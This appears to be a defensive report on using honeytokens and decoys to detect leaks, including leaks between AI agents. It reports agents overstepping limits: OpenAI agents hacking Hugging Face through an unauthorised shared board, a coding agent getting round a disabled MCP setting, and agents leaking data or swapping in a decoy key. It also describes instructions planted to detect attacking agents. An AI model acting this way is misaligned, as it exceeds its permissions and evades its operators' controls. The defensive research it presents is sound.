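A second group of alarms is closer to a leak between programs. On 3 September, machines at addresses other than the thieves' used decoy keys to make 34 calls in one second, checking the limits on sending emails and text messages. hrbrmstr attributes these calls to a separate operator. The alarm proves that the keys had moved from one machine to another, but it doesn't show whether somebody sold them or one operator ran both machines. The post's figures are also somewhat unreliable, since it gives a total of 25 refused calls but describes bursts that add up to more than 50.

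### Why the visitor's name was worthless

When a program requests a web page, it sends a user-agent string that gives its name. The thief's script used between 43 and 473 different names per run. Many were the names of AI companies' web crawlers, such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and xAI's GrokBot.

Any program can send any name, so the name was no evidence of who was visiting. A server that admitted well-known crawlers by name would have let the thief in, and an investigator who trusted the log might have blamed xAI. Checking the visitor's network address is more reliable, because the AI companies publish ways to verify their crawlers. A request sent under the name GrokBot from a Google Cloud machine fails this check. But the address identifies only a rented machine, and hrbrmstr cannot tell whether one person controlled all six.

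The firm would have the same problem if its agents signed their own messages, because another agent could sign as the finance agent. The harness therefore has to record the real sender.

### The voter list with invented voters

The closest real-world parallel to one agent passing another's data to a third comes from Alberta, Canada. Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, gives registered parties a list of the province's 2.9 million voters. The news site Western Standard reported that each copy contains its own set of fictitious names and numbers.

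In April 2026, a separatist group called the Centurion Project was running a searchable database of Alberta's voters. The group said its data came from public sources. According to a CBC News court report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*, investigators traced the database to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had lawfully received. The database included invented voters who existed only in that party's copy. They are strong evidence against the group's explanation, because public sources would not have contained them.

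The information therefore went from the agency to an authorised recipient and then to a group that had no right to it. The false names did not show how the group got it from the recipient. According to Culture Alberta's *Calls for class action lawsuit grow after massive Alberta voter data leak*, the agency's lawyer said at the court hearing that it was still trying to find out whether somebody had handed the list over or picked it up from a desk. The party's leader told the Western Standard that the party had given contracted vendors access to the list, which the law allows. To trace the leak past the party, investigators would have needed different false names in each vendor's copy.

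The first alert also came from other information rather than from the false names. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) states that the agency received credible information about the database on 27 April. It ordered the group to stop the next day and obtained a court injunction on 30 April. The list had already spread by then, and the agency sent 566 cease-and-desist letters to people whom the group had identified as having access, 21 of whom had full copies. That count may be too low, because the group may not have named everyone, according to rdnewsNOW's *Scope of access to leaked Alberta voter list may be incomplete* (2026). Police confirmed on 7 May that they were investigating (Alberta RCMP, 2026).

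The same decoys then gave the agency a use alarm for paper petitions. In Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), the agency's head ordered staff to look for the party's false names among the signatures on citizens' petitions. An invented person cannot sign a petition, so a match would suggest that somebody had forged signatures by copying names from the leaked list.

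It would probably miss a small forgery. If the list contained 100 false names and a forger copied 10,000 names at random, the chance of copying at least one false name would be about 29%. With 1,000 copied names, it would be about 3%.

### A marked post in an AI system's answers

The discussion site Reddit sued the AI company Perplexity and three web-scraping companies, accusing them in its *Complaint* (2025) of taking Reddit content from Google's search results without permission. Reddit says it created a decoy post that only Google's search engine could read, and that Perplexity's answer engine reproduced the contents within hours.

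If that is true, the text travelled from Reddit to Google and then to Perplexity. Reddit could detect this without access to Perplexity's computers, just as the firm could question the supplier's agent about a planted town.

But the test post does not show which company passed the text to Perplexity. Reddit alleges that Perplexity worked with at least one of the three scrapers it sued. Any of the three, or a company Reddit did not sue, could have copied the same Google results.

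Perplexity used this gap in its defence, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2026) that Reddit does not accuse it of scraping anything itself. Perplexity had earlier complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing, and argued that merely buying scraped data does not make it liable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

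The judge let the central claims proceed in July 2026 but dismissed some others, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The ruling concerns whether the allegations would break the law if true, and no court has yet found that they are true.

### Looking for AI agents among the attackers

The script that stole the Amazon keys may not have used an AI model. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) made an early attempt to tell AI agents from other attackers. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses and hid instructions in the login message, command output and some files. One instruction was to enter a made-up command followed by the name of the first US president.

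An ordinary bot cannot follow such an instruction, while a person can but needs time to read and type. The researchers' own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds. They therefore counted visitors who followed the instruction as potential AI agents, and those who also replied quickly as confirmed agents.

Palisade Research's honeypot servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, eight of them from potential AI agents. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 appear to be separate attempts, not separate agents, because they came from only seven addresses, two of which account for four attempts each.

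A false-alarm rate of one in a million would be enough to explain all eight original detections. The most likely false alarm is a curious person following the instruction. In one of the eight sessions, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that this visitor was human.

The count may also be far too low, because the method detects only agents that obey planted instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, point out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. They also cite an attacking agent that identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without the list. Detections could therefore fall while the number of attacking agents rises.

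Their own traps use a model's wording to help identify it, rather than relying on its obedience. A decoy service might release a set of credentials only after the visitor writes a short record explaining a change to the system, which different models word differently. In tests with 15 models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time, using both the wording and any name the agent gave. Agents ordered to give a false name still left clues in their wording. The thief's forged crawler names could not have hidden such clues either. The tests used the researchers' own agents, though, and real attackers may be harder to identify.

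A honeypot's location also determines what it can catch. Reworr and Volkov watched public login servers, which a careful attacker with a chosen target has little reason to visit. In a policy report on detecting AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, which targeted about 30 organisations. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. They say policymakers lack the data to judge how common such attacks are, and recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents.

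### No published leak between two AI agents

There appears to be no published field case in which a honeytoken exposed a leak from one AI agent to another.

Agents outside the laboratory have opportunities to leak information. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million members. It classed 18.28% of the posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and found attempts to obtain credentials among them, though these are not proven leaks. Giving an agent a decoy key could help show whether such attempts succeed.

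Over several days in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first detected the intrusion through AI-assisted analysis of its security logs, not through a decoy.

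The lack of cases is weak evidence that such leaks are rare. Agents in the *AgentLeak* tests leaked data to each other in most runs, even without an attacker. It seems more likely that few companies have planted honeytokens between their agents, or that companies that caught a leak did not disclose it.

### Leaks that nobody counted

The number of events detected in the field is roughly the true number multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. Eight detected agents could mean there were eight in total if the method never misses, or 800 if it catches 1%. Researchers can calculate the miss rate in a laboratory because they know how many leaks took place, but in the field they see only the leaks they caught.

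The Alberta case was discovered because the group put its database where investigators could search it. Other recipients' copies also contain false names, but if somebody privately used a copy to choose which doors to knock on, the agency might never find out.

Field cases also have no comparison group. hrbrmstr's honeypots gave keys to anyone, so the number of thefts is weak evidence of how often thieves take real keys from ordinary servers. Testing whether decoys reduce theft would require comparing similar servers with and without them, as *Optional Traps* did on a small scale. Nobody can tell whether the false names in Alberta's lists deterred other recipients from leaking, because there are no unmarked copies to compare.

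Published cases probably also make decoys look more effective than they are. People write up a decoy that catches a thief within ten seconds because it makes a good story, but they rarely write up one that catches nothing for a year, even if real secrets leaked past it.

Two independent records can reveal some of the missed events. The Brussels machine that tried a decoy key on 3 September does not appear in the honeypots' logs, which end 20 minutes before the theft. hrbrmstr learned of the theft only because the thief used the key. If the thief had saved the key for later, neither record would have shown the theft at the time.

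## Putting honeytokens into a working multi-agent system

No one has published a deployment of honeytokens between a firm's own agents, but a firm can adapt products made for catching intruders. The firm with the finance, support and purchasing agents would have to define the allowed sets first, because a code that belongs in one agent's messages is evidence of a leak if it appears in another's.

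### Mapping who may know what

The security team lists each kind of information and the agents that need it.

| Information | Finance | Support | Purchasing | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins and yearly budgets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highest price for the current part | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Customers' addresses and complaints | No | Yes | No | No |
| Part specification and delivery date | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

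Each "no" marks a leak that a honeytoken could reveal. The full map needs a separate version for each task, because the finance agent doesn't generally need customers' addresses but does need a customer's address to mail a refund.

The team then compares the map with the agents' actual permissions. If the purchasing agent can open the folder with the margins, the team should remove that access before planting a token there. The price limit is a better place for a token, because the purchasing agent must receive the limit but not pass it on, and file permissions can't stop it from doing so.

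### Making tokens that fit their surroundings

A random code such as K7Q2-88VD is easy to search for, but it looks odd in notes where every real discount code resembles SPRING20. A honeytoken needs a believable format and believable text around it.

Language models can write that text. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) used them to produce seven kinds of decoy, including invoices, log files and databases. They built 210 prompts from 16 interchangeable parts, which specified what to generate, what data the user would supply, the decoy's properties and the output format. For honeywords, they used an existing tool to measure how often an attacker could pick out the real password. The attacker succeeded 15.15% of the time against GPT-3.5's honeywords and 29.29% against those made by Juels and Rivest's methods. With 20 passwords per account, blind guessing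 would succeed 5% of the time, so the attacker still did better than chance against GPT-3.5's honeywords. The best prompt for one model was not always the best for another, and the models are now old, so the firm would have to test its own prompts.

Weinberg's PHANTOM does without a language model. It fills in templates from a profile of the organisation, which lists its web domain, services, databases and teams. A fake Amazon key for a payments company then comes with a user name like payflow_payments_api_deploy instead of "admin". Weinberg compared 32 of these tokens with 32 generic ones, using a believability score:

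B = 0.2 Sᵥ + 0.3 S꜀ + 0.2 Sₙ + 0.3 Sₕ

Sᵥ measures correct format, S꜀ fit with the organisation, Sₙ realistic randomness, and Sₕ acceptance by human reviewers. PHANTOM's tokens scored 0.778 on average, compared with 0.576 for the generic ones. Human reviewers accepted 100% of PHANTOM's tokens and 6.2% of the generic ones.

However, no human reviewed the tokens. A program calculated Sₕ, mostly from S꜀, which rises when a token contains the organisation's own names, and PHANTOM inserts those names. The three scanners in the test were also simulated, and one of them gave higher scores to tokens with those names. The published totals are also inconsistent with the published components, for which the formula gives 0.83 and 0.43. Amazon key identifiers normally have 20 characters, but PHANTOM's recipe produces 21, and its format check requires the same wrong length. A thief's script that checks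 the length would discard all of these keys.

The principle still makes sense, because contradictions were among the clues that made agents in *Honeyval* suspect a decoy. The firm should copy its own formats and names, but use an ordinary program to generate the random characters. A language model asked for a random code tends to favour some patterns, which would make the calculation that chance matches almost never happen less reliable. If the program inserts the code after the model has written the text, the code also stays out of the model's logs.

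An invented key works only for text matching, because Amazon will not alert anyone when somebody tries a key it never issued. To get an alarm when someone uses a key, the firm needs a genuine key whose permissions deny everything, like the ones that thieves took from hrbrmstr's honeypots. Similarly, the web shop has to recognise K7Q2-88VD to refuse it and raise an alarm.

### Assigning tokens and keeping the register

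Each agent gets its own code in every document that several agents share, and each link between two agents gets another. The token register might begin like this:

| Token | Planted in | Who may hold it | Use alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7Q2-88VD | Finance agent's notes | Finance | Web shop |
| M4TX-91PC | Note with the price limit | Finance, purchasing | None |
| R8WN-35HJ | Messages from finance to purchasing | Finance, purchasing | None |
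| An Amazon key | Old settings file on the purchasing agent's server | Nobody | Amazon |

It also needs the dates when the team planted and retired each token, and a note of every backup or test script that contains one.

No agent should be able to read the register. This includes agents outside the business workflow, such as a coding agent that maintains the harness or a model that sorts security alerts. People can also expose a token to agents by pasting it into a chat channel that agents read.

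The software that searches messages can store a hash, or fingerprint, of each honeytoken instead of a readable list. The AI security company Dreadnode describes a method for testing customers' agents in which the customer plants a decoy and hands over only its hash (*Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*). An ordinary hash gives short codes little protection, because a computer that tests ten billion codes a second could try all 2.8 trillion eight-character codes in under five minutes and find the ones that match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this as long as the search software keeps the key from the agents.

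### Placing tokens in memory, documents and tool results

The code for the price limit belongs on the same line as the price, for example "Limit for steel brackets: €80 (ref. M4TX-91PC)". When an agent writes to shared memory, the harness can attach a new code to the entry. It can also mark tool results, for example by adding a made-up case reference to each customer record sent from the database to the support agent. Using a new reference for every lookup shows which lookup leaked, and the made-up references are never stored in the database.

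Fake keys, by contrast, belong where a thief or a straying agent would look. The script that stole from hrbrmstr's honeypots requested the settings files of AI coding assistants by name, including .claude.json and .cursor/mcp.json. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, suggests putting a fake backup beside the real file of Amazon keys, or adding a made-up database address to a configuration file that raises an alarm when a program looks up the address (Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*). He warns that decoy web links cause the most false alarms, because people click on them and indexing programs fetch every link they find.

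### Decoy tool servers

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent's software reads a settings file that lists MCP servers, connects to one, fetches a list of its tools and may then call a tool. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* presents a decoy MCP server whose tools seem to hand out credentials for other services. The owner adds it to a settings file and chooses when it should raise an alarm:

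- **On connection.** This suits a company that doesn't use MCP, where any connection is suspicious.
- **On a tool call.** This suits a company that does use MCP, because ordinary software may connect and read the list of tools without the agent wanting any of them.

In the second case, Thinkst advises leaving the decoy's entry switched off so the company's own agents don't connect to it. Zeltser explains that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, you can do this by adding the server's name to a list of disabled servers.

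Switching off the entry may not keep agents away from the decoy. In an example from Thinkst, an organisation had disabled MCP altogether, but a coding agent read the settings file, wrote its own commands to contact the server, listed the tools and, when asked, called one. Thinkst counts this as a bonus because the decoy can catch agents that get around a company's restrictions. But an honest agent could do the same while trying to be helpful, and Thinkst gives no figures for how often this happens.

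A decoy server mainly catches agents that explore. It could also reveal a leak between agents if the firm listed a different decoy server in each agent's settings. If the purchasing agent called a tool on a server listed only in the finance agent's settings, the contents of those settings must have reached the purchasing agent. The alert gives the caller's network address, the type of request and the name of the tool, so the team could tell which agent made the call only if each agent had its own address.

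### Keeping honest agents from acting on false records

If 5 of 100 customer records are invented and list average-sized orders, the finance agent's sales total will be about 5% too high. The support agent might also write to a customer who doesn't exist. Using a code in a spare field of a real record as the honeytoken avoids both problems, because the customer exists and no calculation uses the code.

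If the firm needs whole invented records, its tools can keep them from distorting normal work. The database tool can leave them out of totals, and the email tool can accept a message to an invented customer and discard it without returning an error, which would reveal that the customer is fake. If an agent adds up the rows itself, its total will include the invented records, and the difference from the tool's total would also expose them. Before launch, the team can run the same tasks with and without the honeytokens and compare the results.

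When the honeytokens are fake keys, the firm can instruct every agent to use only the credentials it has been given. This might have stopped the honest agent in *Optional Traps* that swapped its working key for a decoy. The rule would make sense even in a system without decoys, so it doesn't reveal that this one has them.

### Choosing detection points

The firm can search at several points, and each misses something.

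| Detection point | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for messages between agents | Codes in requests, delegated tasks and reports | Anything that travels through shared memory |
| Writes to shared memory | Codes, before another agent reads them | Codes already in memory |
| Tool arguments | Codes in a search query or web form | A tool that opens the file itself |
| Outgoing traffic | Codes that leave the firm | Encrypted traffic that the firm cannot open |
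| Services that fake keys seem to open | Use of a key, however the leaker disguised it | Keys that nobody tries |

A request hook such as Anthropic's can check the text one last time before the recipient's model reads it. Detection is slowest at the services where the honeytokens are used. According to Zeltser, alerts for the Amazon keys that Thinkst provides can arrive 2 to 30 minutes after use, which is too late to stop a thief who tries a key within seconds.

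The other detection points can share one matching routine for eight-character codes:

```
function check(text, sender, readers, channel):
    alarms = empty list
    for each form in readable_forms(text):
        clean = uppercase(form)
        clean = replace lookalike letters in clean with A to Z
        clean = remove everything except A to Z and 0 to 9 from clean
        for each run of 8 characters in clean:
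            entry = register.find(keyed_hash(run))
            if entry exists and any reader is not in entry.may_hold:
                add (entry.number, sender, readers, channel, time) to alarms
    if alarms is empty:
        deliver text
    else:
        hold text and alert the security team

function readable_forms(text):
    forms = [text]
    repeat twice:
        for each form in a copy of forms:
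            decode any Base64, hexadecimal or URL-encoded parts
            add the results to forms
    add a reversed copy of each form
    return forms without duplicates
```

The readers of a text are all the agents that could see it. A message between agents usually has one reader, but every agent with access to a shared memory counts as a reader of its entries. The price-limit code M4TX-91PC can therefore pass from finance to purchasing without an alarm, but writing it to a memory that the support agent can read triggers one.

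Dreadnode's detector also decodes text before searching it. In the routine above, decoding has to come before converting the text to capitals, because Base64 is case-sensitive. For example, the string SzdRMi04OFZE decodes to K7Q2-88VD, and removing the hyphen leaves the eight characters to look up in the register.

Each extra form creates more chances for an accidental match, but searching ten forms of every 2,000-character message would still produce only about 0.007 false alarms per million innocent messages. The routine still misses codes that an agent encrypts, spells out in words or splits between messages. Joining the last seven characters of each message to the start of the next one would catch a code split across the boundary, but not one with other text between its halves.

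### Testing the alarms

If no alarm goes off, it may be because nothing has leaked, or because a software update routed messages around the gateway. The team can check that leaks are still being caught by sending test tokens through every channel, both plain and encoded. Even if the search finds all 60 test leaks in one channel, the true miss rate for leaks of that kind could still be about 5%.

Dreadnode's software tests whole agents. It creates a harmless token, plants an instruction meant to make the agent leak it, and looks for the token in the agent's output, in its tool calls and at a collection server. The tokens begin with "DN-CANARY", which makes them easy to find and remove afterwards, but an agent that reads this label may realise it is being tested. The tokens are therefore useful for checking that the search finds leaked tokens, but not for estimating how often agents leak.

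Dreadnode also gives each token an expiry time, and a test cannot close while any of its tokens is live. A forgotten test token in shared memory would cause false alarms for months, so the firm should take similar precautions and preferably test on a copy of the system.

### When an alarm goes off

Suppose the gateway finds K7Q2-88VD in the purchasing agent's message to the supplier. The team could respond in this order:

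1. Hold the message, and save the agent's context window and the relevant logs before the task ends and the harness discards them.
2. Suspend the purchasing agent's link to the supplier. The finance and support agents can keep working.
3. Check for an innocent copy or a wrong entry in the register.
4. Search earlier messages and memory for the same code and for link codes, to find the route.
5. Read the messages around the alarm for real secrets, with a model judge to help if there are many.
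6. Change any exposed passwords. The team can't make the supplier forget a price limit, so a person may have to take over the negotiation if an earlier message revealed it.
7. Correct the permission or instruction that allowed the leak, and replace the token.

The alert should give the token's register number, not the token itself, because agents may read the alert channel. After a use alarm, there is no message to hold. The fake key can do no damage, but the team should replace any real keys stored in the same file.

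### When to replace a token

A token loses value once it has appeared in an alert, a log or an investigator's notes, because an agent that reads one of these can repeat it innocently. Training on old transcripts can cause a longer-lasting problem, because the purchasing agent's next model might write K7Q2-88VD from memory without having received anything from the finance agent. The team should remove tokens from the transcripts before training and plant new ones afterwards, because the model cannot have memorized a code that the team generated after collecting the training data.

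Retired codes should stay in the register with their dates. If the finance notes get a new code every month and May's code turns up in August, the text probably came from a copy made in May. Tokens from a public service can become recognisable. Zeltser notes that researchers have catalogued identifying features of the tokens Thinkst hosts, and he recommends running your own token service when the stakes are high.

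### Exchanges with another company's agent

The firm cannot see what the supplier's agent does with a message, so it relies on alarms that go off when a honeytoken is used, link codes that turn up elsewhere, or questions such as the ranking test with 100 towns.

Some open-source projects get outside agents to include a token in what they submit. NetworkManager, a program that handles network connections on Linux, has an instruction file for coding agents. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, reports that the file contains an instruction for any AI contributing to the project to include the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief, in its messages. Automatic checks then look for the word, which indicates that an AI probably wrote the submission. The project doesn't need access to the contributor's computer to do this.

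This method relies on agents following instructions, and a person who reads the message can delete the word. It would also be a bad idea in a negotiation, because a hidden order in a message to the supplier's agent is a prompt injection, and the supplier would have good reason to treat it as an attack. A false price or delivery date could mislead the supplier. A meaningless reference number is safer, but the American standards agency NIST's entry on decoys, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, notes that an organisation may need legal advice before using decoys.

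The firm could send a cooperative supplier hashes of the tokens, as Dreadnode's customers do, and the supplier could search its own logs and report any matches. The codes would have to be longer than eight characters, because the supplier would have everything needed to compute the hashes and could guess short codes. Guessing a code of 20 random letters and digits would take trillions of years at ten billion guesses a second. A dishonest supplier could choose not to report a match, so this would help only with leaks that the supplier also wants to find.

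### Permission limits and information-flow control

Honeytokens reveal leaks, while permission limits and information-flow control aim to prevent them. A permission limit stops the purchasing agent from opening the margins folder, but it can't stop the agent from passing on a price it needs for its work.

Human approval is another option, but in *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. Anthropic therefore also limits what an agent's environment lets it do.

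Information-flow control labels each piece of data with a list of who may receive it. When an agent combines several pieces, only recipients listed on every label may receive the result. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the price limit, whose label lists finance and purchasing, and the delivery date, whose label also lists the supplier. If the agent then writes to the supplier about delivery, the system blocks the message even if it doesn't mention the price limit, because the limit was in the agent's context and could have influenced any word.

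Under this strict rule, the purchasing agent could never write to the supplier after reading the limit. The firm could split it into two agents, one that talks to the supplier and one that holds the limit and answers only "accept" or "reject". But those answers also reveal information about the limit. If it is a whole number of euros from 80 to 100 and the supplier can test prices without committing to them, five answers are enough to find it, and a honeytoken would miss this leak too.

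Prevention should come first for the most valuable secrets, because an alarm cannot make a leaked price limit secret again. But labels and permissions depend on people setting them correctly, and filters can block real work, as the masking test in *AgentLeak* showed. Honeytokens take little effort to add and provide a check on these other controls. If a planted code crosses a boundary that the permissions were supposed to close, the team learns of the mistake even if it didn't know where to look. SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys* reports that security companies make a similar case for decoys on ordinary networks, where an intruder with a stolen but valid login looks like a normal user.

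### Why decoys remain optional

Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, writes that he has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys, so security teams have to find time for them alongside compulsory measures. He quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who said in 2018 that companies saw decoys as one more thing on the network to deal with. A year later, an analyst at Gartner advised buyers to check how many working hours vendors' products actually needed. Larger companies bought four of the five leading vendors on one 2021 list, and some products for managing identities and access now include decoys.

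Zeltser thinks AI has strengthened the case for decoys. AI finds software flaws faster than companies can fix them, and a decoy key can expose an intruder who came in through an unknown flaw. Attacks also move faster, and false targets can use up an attacking agent's time and money. His argument most relevant to leaks between agents is that employees' own AI agents may exceed their task without anyone intending harm. He still doubts that decoys will become standard, because the same developments give security teams more urgent work.

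On 16 September 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published its first guidance on decoys, the 22-page *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*. Starks (2026), in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*, quotes an agency official who called decoys a low-cost way to detect intruders. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for small and medium-sized organisations, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. CISA rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high. It advises organisations to place decoys in high-value areas, compare them with known attack methods, and keep testing them with simulated attacks.

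CISA says a good alarm should respond to a realistic threat, stand apart from normal behaviour, work with existing monitoring and lead to a clear response, according to the summary in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026). CISA's guidance treats any contact with a honeytoken as suspicious, so a firm whose honeytokens are codes that its agents read every day also needs a list of who may hold each one.

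CISA also warns that a decoy must not give an attacker a way into real systems, so the firm should run a decoy tool server apart from its own network. It suggests saving money by using security software that an organisation already owns. Zeltser advises teams to add decoys to projects they are already focusing on, such as managing secret keys or introducing AI agents. The firm has to set its agents' permissions and route their messages anyway, so it could add the codes and the search at the same time. Somebody would still have to keep the register up to date.
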